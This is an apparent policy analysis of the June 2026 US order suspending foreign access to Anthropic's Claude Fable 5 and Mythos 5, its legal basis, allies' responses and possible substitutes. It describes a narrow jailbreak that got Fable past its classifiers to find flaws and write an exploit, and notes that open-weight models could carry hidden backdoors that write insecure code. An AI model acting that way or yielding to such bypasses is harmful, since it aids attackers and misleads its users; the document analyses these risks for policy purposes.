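Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can exploit a hub. It can collect the information that passes through the hub (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). Both require authority over the hub and domestic laws and agencies that let the state use that authority. The United States could do both with SWIFT, which has its headquarters in Belgium, but only when its allies agreed. With the internet, it could collect information without their consent, but it had no domestic institutions that would let it demand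 another country's removal from the network.

Farrell and Newman's argument predates today's frontier models but applies well to them. The main American developers and cloud companies are hubs, the US government has authority over them, and export control law gives it a way to cut off foreigners. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* compares this power to China's over magnets and Iran's over the Strait of Hormuz. The panopticon effect is also possible. Anthropic discovered the GTG-1002 campaign by watching how customers used its model, and a government that could demand such records would learn a lot about other countries. Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states". They warn that a producer can withdraw access within days, even from an ally.

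Chips are different because no single state controls all the hubs. Making the best chips requires a Dutch machine and, in most cases, a Taiwanese factory. Farrell and Newman expect states to coordinate when control is divided like this. So the same American administration might work hard to win allies' agreement on chip-making equipment and then restrict an AI model without consulting them. This could happen without any change in its opinion of those allies, because it needs their cooperation only on the equipment.

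Other scholars think this kind of power is weaker than it looks. Farrell and Newman cite Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who argued that networks have several possible hubs and that imbalances tend to shrink. Farrell and Newman answer that hubs are hard to displace in the short to medium term, though they accept that networks may change eventually. With AI, alternatives already exist. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, countries outside the United States must choose between models they could lose at any time and domestic or largely Chinese open-source models, which are a step behind and carry their own risks. Each time a government closes a chokepoint, it gives others another reason to pay for a way around it, even if that means building their own models.

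### Politics, China and commerce

Ministers and officials make a country's decisions, and what is good for the country may be bad for them. If a factory cuts 500 jobs because of a new export control, its workers know whom to blame, but nobody can point to the cyberattack abroad that the control prevented. Ministries may also disagree, as when a trade ministry hopes to sell an AI model to an ally but a security agency wants to keep it at home.

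American AI policy in 2026 had conflicting aims. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, pointed out that an administration keen to export American AI had ordered a leading developer to deny foreigners its newest models. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the White House had come to judge partners by how they could help the United States win the AI race, and shared values and security interests were no longer enough. The White House also criticised Europe for lacking a robust AI industry. That criticism is hard to reconcile with promoting American AI exports, because a stronger European industry would compete with American companies.

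Governments also disagree about China, and this can be mistaken for distrust. Suppose the two countries in the earlier example, where both must act, are deciding whether to stop selling a certain machine to China. Washington thinks the joint result is worth 4, but the other government thinks it is worth only 1. Since the effort costs 2, the other government won't join, even if it is certain that Washington will keep its word. More reassurance wouldn't help, so Washington would have to change the other government's mind about the danger, pay it or threaten it.

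Commercial rivalry can give a government a reason to stay out of a control even when it trusts its partner to join. Suppose both governments value the control at 4, but a country that keeps selling while its partner stops can take over the partner's customers. If those sales are worth 3, a country whose partner joins gets 3 by staying out and only 2 by joining. Each country then does better by staying out whatever the other does, as in the case where efforts add up. Governments could weaken their safety rules to attract developers for the same reason. Promises are then not enough, and each government will want a way to check what the other's companies sell.

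### Promises that may not last

Governments deal with one another for years, which should make cooperation easier. Suppose that, in the example where efforts add up, A and B decide every year whether to contribute, and each stops for good once it sees that the other has held back. Let *q* be the chance that the arrangement survives from one year to the next. If both contribute every year, each can expect a total of 1 + *q* + *q*² + ..., which equals 1/(1 - *q*). A government that holds back gets 1.5 in the first year and nothing after that, so contributing is better if *q* is above one third.

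That threshold is low, but it rises if cheating is hard to detect. If B takes two years to notice that A has stopped contributing, *q* must be above about 58 per cent. Incident reporting has this problem, since a government that receives no reports from an ally can't easily tell whether the ally is hiding incidents or had none to report.

Elections can lower *q* too. The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018 under a different president from the one who had negotiated it. It then reimposed sanctions that also hit foreign companies with no presence in the United States. As Farrell and Newman recount, France's finance minister objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". European governments had supported the agreement but could not protect their companies from the sanctions.

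American AI policy has changed even within one presidency. According to CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, the administration began by repealing safety rules and ending mandatory reporting. In June 2026, it introduced a voluntary 30-day review of the most advanced models before release, and then used export controls that made oversight compulsory in practice. An ally that had based its plans on any of these policies would have had to start again. Putting an agreement into a treaty or a domestic law would make it harder to reverse, but also slower to conclude and harder to update as models improve.

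### The case for acting alone

A government may have good reasons not to wait for its allies, most obviously that AI can advance faster than negotiations. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continues, models will be able to handle tasks nearly six times as long after a year of negotiation. The EU-US Trade and Technology Council took almost two years to publish its first 65 shared definitions.

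Governments may also keep an unfixed flaw secret from their partners because each partner that learns about it might leak it. If each of ten partner governments has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all ten keep it is only about 60 per cent. Until a fix is ready, a government may sensibly tell only the company that can make one.

Acting alone also spares a government the need for unanimous agreement, which lets the most reluctant member block a decision or weaken it until it achieves little. It can adopt a stricter rule than the group would accept, and drop the rule without reopening negotiations if it turns out to be a mistake. Other governments can see how the rule works before they copy it. Where the strongest single effort protects everyone, one state may be enough.

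These are good arguments against giving every ally a veto, but they don't justify failing to warn allies. Calling an ally a few hours before a restriction takes effect doesn't delay it, and reveals little that the ally won't soon learn anyway. Acting alone also fails when both countries must act, because the country that acts loses 2 and gains nothing.

A sudden decision by one government can also damage cooperation on other matters. Suppose an ally thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Washington will keep its side of an agreement to protect model weights. In the example where both must act, the ally can expect to gain 0.4 by doing its part. If a sudden American decision on something else lowers that estimate to 40 per cent, the ally can expect to lose 0.4, and it has reason to stop spending money on protecting weights.

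## What happened when the United States cut off foreign access to two frontier models?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer, including Americans, and the department withdrew the order 18 days later. The United States had restricted exports of AI chips since 2022 but had never enforced export controls against the use of a running model.

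The order came in a private letter, which reporters have seen and quoted in part. Much of the published detail comes from Anthropic, which wanted access to its models restored and had just filed confidentially to go public. Officials have said less, and they disagree with the company about how serious the security problem was.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was for the general public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cyber security work. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and block those that look like hacking. Anyone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would have had a model close to Mythos.

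Researchers at Amazon bypassed some of these safeguards, using a technique known as a jailbreak. Their prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little apparent reason to exaggerate.

After the government learned of the report, officials called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to *AI #173* (thezvi), Amodei explained why he saw no need to shut the model down, and the officials complained that he was not taking the problem seriously enough. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Sacks's account and the company's.

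The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could have access to either model. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Reuters also saw the letter and reported, in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic says, however, that the letter gave no specific details of the danger.

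The order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, including inside the United States. A company can block most users abroad by checking where their internet connections come from, but that won't identify a French engineer working in Boston. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Many requests don't come from a person who has logged in. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that they may come through an API from a company's internal tools or from autonomous agents, and foreign employees may be using any of these. To comply while keeping American customers, Anthropic would have needed to know who worked for each of them. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic turned off both models for all customers.

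That weekend more than 80 cyber security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, on Monday 15 June.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It let organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees use Mythos without a licence, and made the same exception for Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This was much easier to administer, because Anthropic only had to check whether a customer was on the list, not the nationality of the customer's employees. The approved organisations were American, so a French citizen working for one of them could use Mythos but a French bank could not. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

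On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing his department's new evaluation of the risk that they would be diverted. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes his announcement on X.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The general public | A small group of Glasswing partners |
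| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | US organisations on the government's list |
| From 1 July | Users worldwide | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

The last row is less certain for Mythos. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that it was still working with the government to restore access for other Glasswing partners, some of them abroad. An update the next day said that access to both models had been restored but didn't specify which partners had it. Some foreign defenders may therefore have waited longer than 18 days.

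### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range. It says Amazon's jailbreak was narrow and essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could also produce the one exploit.

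If those tests are right, the order didn't deny attackers anything in Amazon's findings that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic adds that it had set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small breach would usually expose only harmless behaviour. It believes the jailbreak unlocked only requests of this kind.

Sacks described the same jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. The two accounts may differ because Anthropic's comparison covers what Amazon's researchers actually got out of Fable, whereas officials may have worried about what a variation on the technique could produce. To find out what it could produce, someone would have to try the bypass on many attack tasks and compare the results with those of Mythos and of weaker models. Anthropic says the technique revealed no capability unique to Mythos, but its post does not give results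 from such a test.

Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the American counterpart of Britain's AISI, tested Fable's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so if that is right, the department's own experts thought well of the original safeguards, which its Secretary had judged inadequate. But this is Anthropic's summary of their opinion, published on the day the dispute ended.

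The fix was a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, a small but lasting drawback for users everywhere.

One problem was that the industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed four criteria: how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. By Anthropic's own account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the other two, because it took little more than a request to fix some code.

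### The legal basis

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology for national security reasons. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", and it is why the order could apply to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that such a control might have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

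BIS normally controls an item by publishing a rule. It can act much faster by sending an is-informed letter to tell one company that a named item now needs a licence. The letter takes effect without public comment. BIS had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick's letter relied on two powers. The first, under the Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second, under the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when an item might be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

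Neither power clearly covers a customer's use of a model. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. Model weights would fit the definition more easily, and the 2025 diffusion rule had covered some of them on paper, but people who use Fable through an API never receive its weights. Rozenshtein finds it arguable that the model's answers count as technology when they would help someone build a hacking tool. That would justify blocking those answers. To justify blocking a foreigner who only wants a translation, the government would also have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not tell the two kinds of request apart, which depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

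BIS's past advice is a bigger obstacle. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that letting people abroad use cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that authority, though Congress can also pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already has. Even so, the bill and the opinions together make the department's position look weak.

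The letter's stated reason was also much narrower than its effect: it concerned military intelligence in a few countries, but the order covered ordinary users elsewhere, such as a nurse in Denmark. One practical argument for the wider scope is that an intelligence service can open an account through a front company almost anywhere. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave some factual basis for the concern, but describes a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds as unprecedented.

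Four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned the procedure on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks whether Commerce carried out the interagency review and gave the public notice that the Act requires before the government classifies something as an emerging technology. It also asks what tests Commerce ran, whether rival models could do the same things, and what would persuade the department to lift the order.

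Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an is-informed letter. Commerce could therefore cut off users in every allied country without the agreement of the State Department, which manages relations with those countries.

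The one lawsuit that might have tested the government's theory ended without a ruling on it. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government could use the theory again.

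### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to signal a gentler approach. He was due to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because Sacks had raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The final order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains. The head of the NSA decides which models qualify. The agencies were to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government up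 to 30 days' access before release and work with it to choose trusted partners for early use. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or advance approval for AI models.

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release. The government imposed the licence requirement three days after the launch.

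At the July hearing, a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the process in the June order. So the review is voluntary, but developers who refuse it risk such limits. The Fable case weakens this incentive somewhat, since Anthropic had cooperated and lost the use of its models anyway.

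Anthropic responded by promising the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, advance copies of its threat reports, and computing power for government tests. It said it hoped this could become a template for global coordination, though its promises were to the US government.

### What allies were told

Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, Woodward and Rogoyski write, and the order at first contained no exceptions for allies. Neither Anthropic's nor Reuters' account of the days around the letter mentions consultation with another government. Officials may have consulted one without anyone reporting it, but they had little time. CEPA says the models were disabled within 24 hours of a corporate complaint.

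Britain's AISI had helped try to break Fable's safeguards before the launch, so British officials were better placed than most to judge whether the jailbreak mattered. British users still lost the model along with everyone else. Kessler told Congress that the United States makes its own independent assessments of frontier models, and nothing he is reported to have said suggests that Commerce asked AISI for its findings. Asking might have helped the United States, because AISI's testers had already spent weeks attacking the safeguards and could have said whether Amazon's technique was new.

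In the United States, Dean Ball, who had served briefly in the Trump administration, criticized the shutdown on Britain's behalf. He contrasted the ban on British users with the administration's willingness to export advanced chips to China. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him but records no response from the British government that night.

France and the European Commission could respond within days because the G7 leaders were meeting in Evian. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, President Macron publicly objected that Europe's governments could not rely on a model that someone could turn off overnight. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was more conciliatory. On 17 June she told the leaders and a group of technology executives, including Amodei, that Europe and the United States needed to be "strong partners in AI". She argued that because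 their financial systems were connected, both sides would benefit if European companies could use the best models safely. The leaders also discussed a trusted-partner scheme.

The order mattered particularly to the Commission, which had been negotiating access to Mythos for ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. A Commission spokesman expected ENISA officials to join a meeting with Anthropic in San Francisco on 18 June. ENISA did not yet have the model, so it lost only the prospect of access.

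Based on the public record, the order was a failure to cooperate, whatever the US government intended, and Britain had no say in withdrawing Fable even though it had helped test the model.

### Lost defensive work

Axios wrote that the loss had "stunted" the cyber capabilities of American allies, but gave no figures. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses stopping mid-task because they had built the models into their daily work. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports Legion's claim that every day without Fable eroded its ability to survive. That claim supports Legion's lawsuit, and it concerns a legal software business rather than cyber defence. None of these accounts shows how many flaws defenders failed to find without the models, or whether any attacker broke in as a result.

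The damage was probably small. Few organisations had Mythos, and they had used it for only three days. Fable was widely available, but its classifiers blocked much security work. Claude Opus 4.8 and competitors' models remained online throughout. But Anthropic says that Mythos finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. If so, a team that switched to a substitute would have missed some flaws.

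Suppose a team finds ten serious flaws a week with Mythos and seven with the best substitute. Over 18 days without Mythos, it would miss about eight. These numbers are invented, and the missed flaws would do harm only if an attacker found them before the team got Mythos back. A Glasswing partner could measure the real number fairly easily by using Mythos to recheck the code it had searched with other models during the shutdown and counting the new flaws. It could then check its records for signs that anyone had exploited those flaws in the meantime.

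The order's benefit is even harder to measure. If a Chinese intelligence service had been about to use the jailbreak, the shutdown would have stopped it from using Fable for 18 days. But Anthropic's tests suggest that the service could have done the same work with Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. The strongest case for a benefit is that the shutdown may have kept someone from finding and using a more serious bypass, but there would be no record of an attack prevented in this way.

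### Competing explanations

Officials present the order as a justified precaution. Kessler denied that it was a reaction to a phone call and said it rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Anthropic's public statements support this argument. It had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, then sold the same underlying model to the public with safeguards that it admitted someone would probably break eventually. If the government couldn't tell on a Friday evening whether someone had broken them, a short pause was a way to find out with little disruption.

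A precaution like this gets harder to defend over time, because testing can resolve the uncertainty that justified it. Anthropic says that on the first day it compared the jailbreak with what other models could do, yet the restrictions on Fable lasted 18 days. A precaution against foreign military intelligence also doesn't explain why the first organisations to regain Mythos were all American, since the government could have vetted a British or French agency too.

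Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, calls the shutdown a kneejerk response with the only tool available, and thinks European fears of a deliberate "kill switch" are exaggerated. He argues that a government could coerce its allies without forcing its most profitable companies to stop selling. The record largely supports him. The administration moved very quickly, skipped the interagency process, cut off its own citizens, and then spent two weeks working out exceptions. It also made no public demand of any ally, which would be strange if it had been trying to win concessions.

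The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal laws on AI, so the government has to improvise with export controls or by declaring a company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. Of these two tools, only export controls could cut off foreign users' access to a model within hours.

A less charitable explanation is that the administration was punishing Anthropic for that earlier quarrel, in which the company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that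 within two weeks the government had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That makes punishment less likely to be the whole explanation, although the order to Anthropic, unlike the request to OpenAI, was backed by criminal penalties.

Woodward and Rogoyski describe the order as closing a chokepoint, in Farrell and Newman's sense. Their account is mostly about power, so it is compatible with Reiners' explanation of the motive. Even a hasty order shows allies what a later administration could do on purpose. Woodward and Rogoyski also point out that customers usually had no contractual remedy. A hospital can insure itself against a supplier's failure, but here the supplier was working normally and the law forbade it to serve the customer.

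Several critics think the order helped China. A July article from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, argues in its title that ad hoc controls on American models could help China. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* suggests that European and Asian customers might look for less erratic suppliers and choose open-weight Chinese models, which nobody can suddenly ban. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese systems. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that Chinese-born researchers would leave American laboratories and go home.

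These predictions about how people respond to unreliable supply are reasonable, but comparing customers' contracts before and after the cutoff would provide better evidence. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because Chinese models were already gaining users through low prices. Beijing could also restrict its companies' future models, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, so a country that switched to them would still face some risk of losing access.

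### US controls in December 2026

In October Reiners wrote that American controls on frontier models had "only tightened" since the G7 leaders discussed a trusted-partner scheme in June. This is wrong as a description of formal controls, because Lutnick withdrew the order for both models and all foreign users. The report Reiners links to dates from 13 June, before the G7 discussion and more than two weeks before the withdrawal.

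The formal controls have since loosened further. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November rescinded the 2025 diffusion rule and its control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models. BIS had already said it would not enforce the old rule, so this changed little in practice.

The same rule does restrict remote access to computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau and certain other places. The rule may therefore affect a Chinese company that rents chips to train its own model, but it will not affect a German company that sends questions to Claude. It has a firmer legal basis than the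 June letter because it regulates physical chips according to how the buyer will use them, which avoids the question of whether remote use is itself an export.

Reiners does have a point about informal control. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, it said that it had told the government who they were and called the arrangement a short-term step. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted a government right to approve customers for their most advanced systems. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* calls the result a de facto licensing regime. Allies may find it harder to deal with than a published rule, which would at least specify which models it covered and how to apply for a licence.

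BIS also still claims the power it used in June. Another is-informed letter would go privately to one company, as the first did, so an ally can't rule one out by reading the published regulations. The ally would probably learn of it from the developer, or when the model stopped working.

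## What do allies do when they cannot count on access?

An ally cannot prevent another order like the one that cut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, but it can limit the damage by paying for a substitute, such as its own model or a published model run on its own computers. A government that does this may become safer but contribute less to joint security, because it has less money left and less need to please its supplier.

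### When a substitute is worth its cost

A government may build a substitute even if it thinks its supplier will probably never cut off its access. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country would lose 10 units if it lost access, and that a substitute which fully replaces that access costs 3. If *p* is the chance of a cut-off while the substitute is still useful, the country can expect to lose 10*p* without the substitute, so building it is worthwhile if *p* is above 30 per cent.

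The table shows how high the chance of being cut off must be before building a substitute is worthwhile. Most substitutes are worse than the original, and if one makes up for only a share *s* of the loss, this threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.3/*s*. Sharing the cost of building lowers it again.

| Share of the loss the substitute makes up for | One country pays 3 | Three countries pay 1 each |
|---|---|---|
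| All of it | 30% | 10% |
| 60% | 50% | 17% |
| 30% | Never pays | 33% |

So a mediocre substitute that no country would build alone may be worth building together, if all three countries can use it fully and none waits for the other two to pay.

The threshold is lower if a substitute would be useful even without a cut-off, for example because it serves a language that American developers neglect or helps the government negotiate a lower price. If that benefit is worth 1, the net cost of the full substitute is 2 and the threshold falls to 20 per cent. But an order cutting off the original may also cut off the substitute, if it runs on a rented American cloud. If there is an even chance of that, the threshold for a full substitute rises to 60 per cent.

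Substitutes mainly weaken cooperation that rests on dependence. Suppose Washington makes access conditional on an export control that would leave the ally 4 units worse off and bring it no benefit. Without a substitute, the ally agrees, because it would lose 10 units if it were cut off. With a substitute that makes up for 70 per cent of that loss, it would lose only 3, so it refuses. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a bargain of this kind, in which the United Arab Emirates limited its technology cooperation with China in return for American chips. If the control made the ally safer by more than 4 units, however, the ally would agree with or without a substitute.

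They also use money that could do more good elsewhere. Woodward and Rogoyski think a country with little to spend almost certainly gets more protection today from improving the basic security of its power stations and hospitals than from training a model.

### The precedent of GPS and Galileo

Europe has already paid for a substitute for GPS, the American satellite navigation service. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and after that it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of denial was enough to make Europe fund Galileo, Russia revive GLONASS and China build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe also had industrial motives, so fear of denial does not explain all of the spending.

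The alliance survived Europe's decision to build Galileo. In 2004 the EU and the United States agreed to make Galileo and GPS compatible, and an ordinary phone now uses both. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, phones could still use GPS. But allies can also lose access to a substitute they share. Britain helped to pay for Galileo, and after leaving the EU it lost access to the encrypted signal reserved for governments.

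AI differs from satellite navigation in ways that mostly make substitution harder. A navigation satellite works for a decade or more and gives a driver much the same information as its American equivalent, while an AI model can fall behind within months. Europe could design and build most of Galileo itself, but it has no equivalent of the American chips used to train frontier models. GPS also broadcasts to everyone in range, so the United States would find it hard to deny the signal to one foreign bank and not to its neighbour, whereas an AI developer can cut off a single customer by closing its account.

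In one respect, allies can find a substitute for AI more easily than for GPS, because they can copy a published model but not a satellite. Woodward and Rogoyski also think that promises of access are less credible for AI than for GPS, because the private companies that supply AI answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. But shareholders usually want foreign customers, so allies may find the companies' interests more reassuring than the government's.

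### Training a frontier model at home

The most complete substitute is a domestic model as good as the best American one. Epoch AI, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, modelled the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run and found that it had multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016, and by 3.5 each year since 2020. Even at the slower rate, a country that spent $1 billion to catch up would need about $5.8 billion to do it again two years later. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, compared with about 5 megawatts for Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol.

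Growth at the frontier may be slowing as developers run short of power, capital and data. Following is also much cheaper than leading, because the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, falling to about an eighth after two years. A determined government can always build a model that matches an older one. That may be good enough for summarising medical records, but not for finding software flaws before an attacker with a newer model does.

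*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by a group of independent experts, considers both developing models in Europe and securing guaranteed access to foreign ones. It concentrates on access because a successful European frontier project would cost so much.

The European Commission has nonetheless chosen EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build a large open model that works in all 24 official EU languages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. The model will have more than 400 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion. Size is a poor guide to quality, but nothing suggests that EUROPA will overtake the American developers. The model's strength in smaller languages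 may matter more to a Latvian ministry than whether EUROPA leads the field.

### National hardware and shared computers

Running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could run published or licensed models for its government and critical services for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for Kimi K3. At the cost per chip of the large clusters above, one running copy would cost about $2 million to $3 million, but a government would need many copies to serve its hospitals and ministries at the same time.

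Older models are good enough for much defensive work, such as sorting security alerts, reviewing code and deciding which fixes to install first. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights of these models locally and practise switching to them, since a website that distributes a model can shut down as easily as an API.

Allies that build their own data centres still get their chips from abroad. A new export ban would not normally stop installed chips from working, but it could prevent the owner from replacing or adding to them. *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026) found Nvidia hardware in nearly every AI infrastructure project in Europe. Foreign investors pay for most of the new AI data centres there, and Americans provide the largest share. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, likewise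 concluded that countries which build national data centres to escape American clouds mostly move their dependence to another layer of American technology.

Small countries can share computers. The EU already runs supercomputers jointly through EuroHPC, and it plans "gigafactories", very large AI data centres with about 100,000 chips each. Each would have less than a fifth of the chips in Colossus 2, the largest data centre of the American developer SpaceXAI. Governments that share a computer also need to agree whose work goes first in a crisis, when all of them may want it at once. Blablová and colleagues note that computing capacity and funding are concentrated in a few western member states, so much of central and eastern Europe may still depend on computers in other countries.

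### Guarantees from the supplier

A guarantee of access could cost less than any of this. In the earlier example, a country that puts the chance of a cut-off at 40 per cent will pay for a full substitute. If the United States could convincingly lower that chance to 20 per cent, the country would save the 3 it would have spent on the substitute, and the United States would keep a customer.

The promise is hard to make convincing. A customer can ask the developer for advance notice and help with moving to another model, but no contract lets a company disobey its own government. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to negotiate assurances directly, as they do for energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand and exceptions for allies. A later administration could still withdraw these assurances, but a promise to consult gives an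 ally some warning, which allies did not have in June, and breaking it would have political consequences for Washington.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the only substitute that is already close to the frontier and that no government can switch off. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best ones trailed the best closed models by about three months on average across general benchmarks, but AISI found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. By AISI's February estimate, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the best open-weight models can complete cyber tasks between about a third and just over half as long as the best closed models can.

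Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with the best closed models in July, although it remained well behind them at writing exploits in a joint British and American test. A defender reviewing ordinary code may hardly notice the difference, but it matters more if an intelligence service is searching the same code with the better model.

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, including Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1. One security objection to using them is that a model could contain hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code for certain users, which researchers cannot yet reliably detect by examining the weights. Running the model on an isolated national computer keeps data from leaking to China, but it doesn't make the code it writes safe. A government can limit the damage by having people or a different model check the work, and by not letting the model act on live systems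 by itself.

If Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing new models, a country that had saved the weights of the old ones could keep using them, but those models would fall further behind each month.

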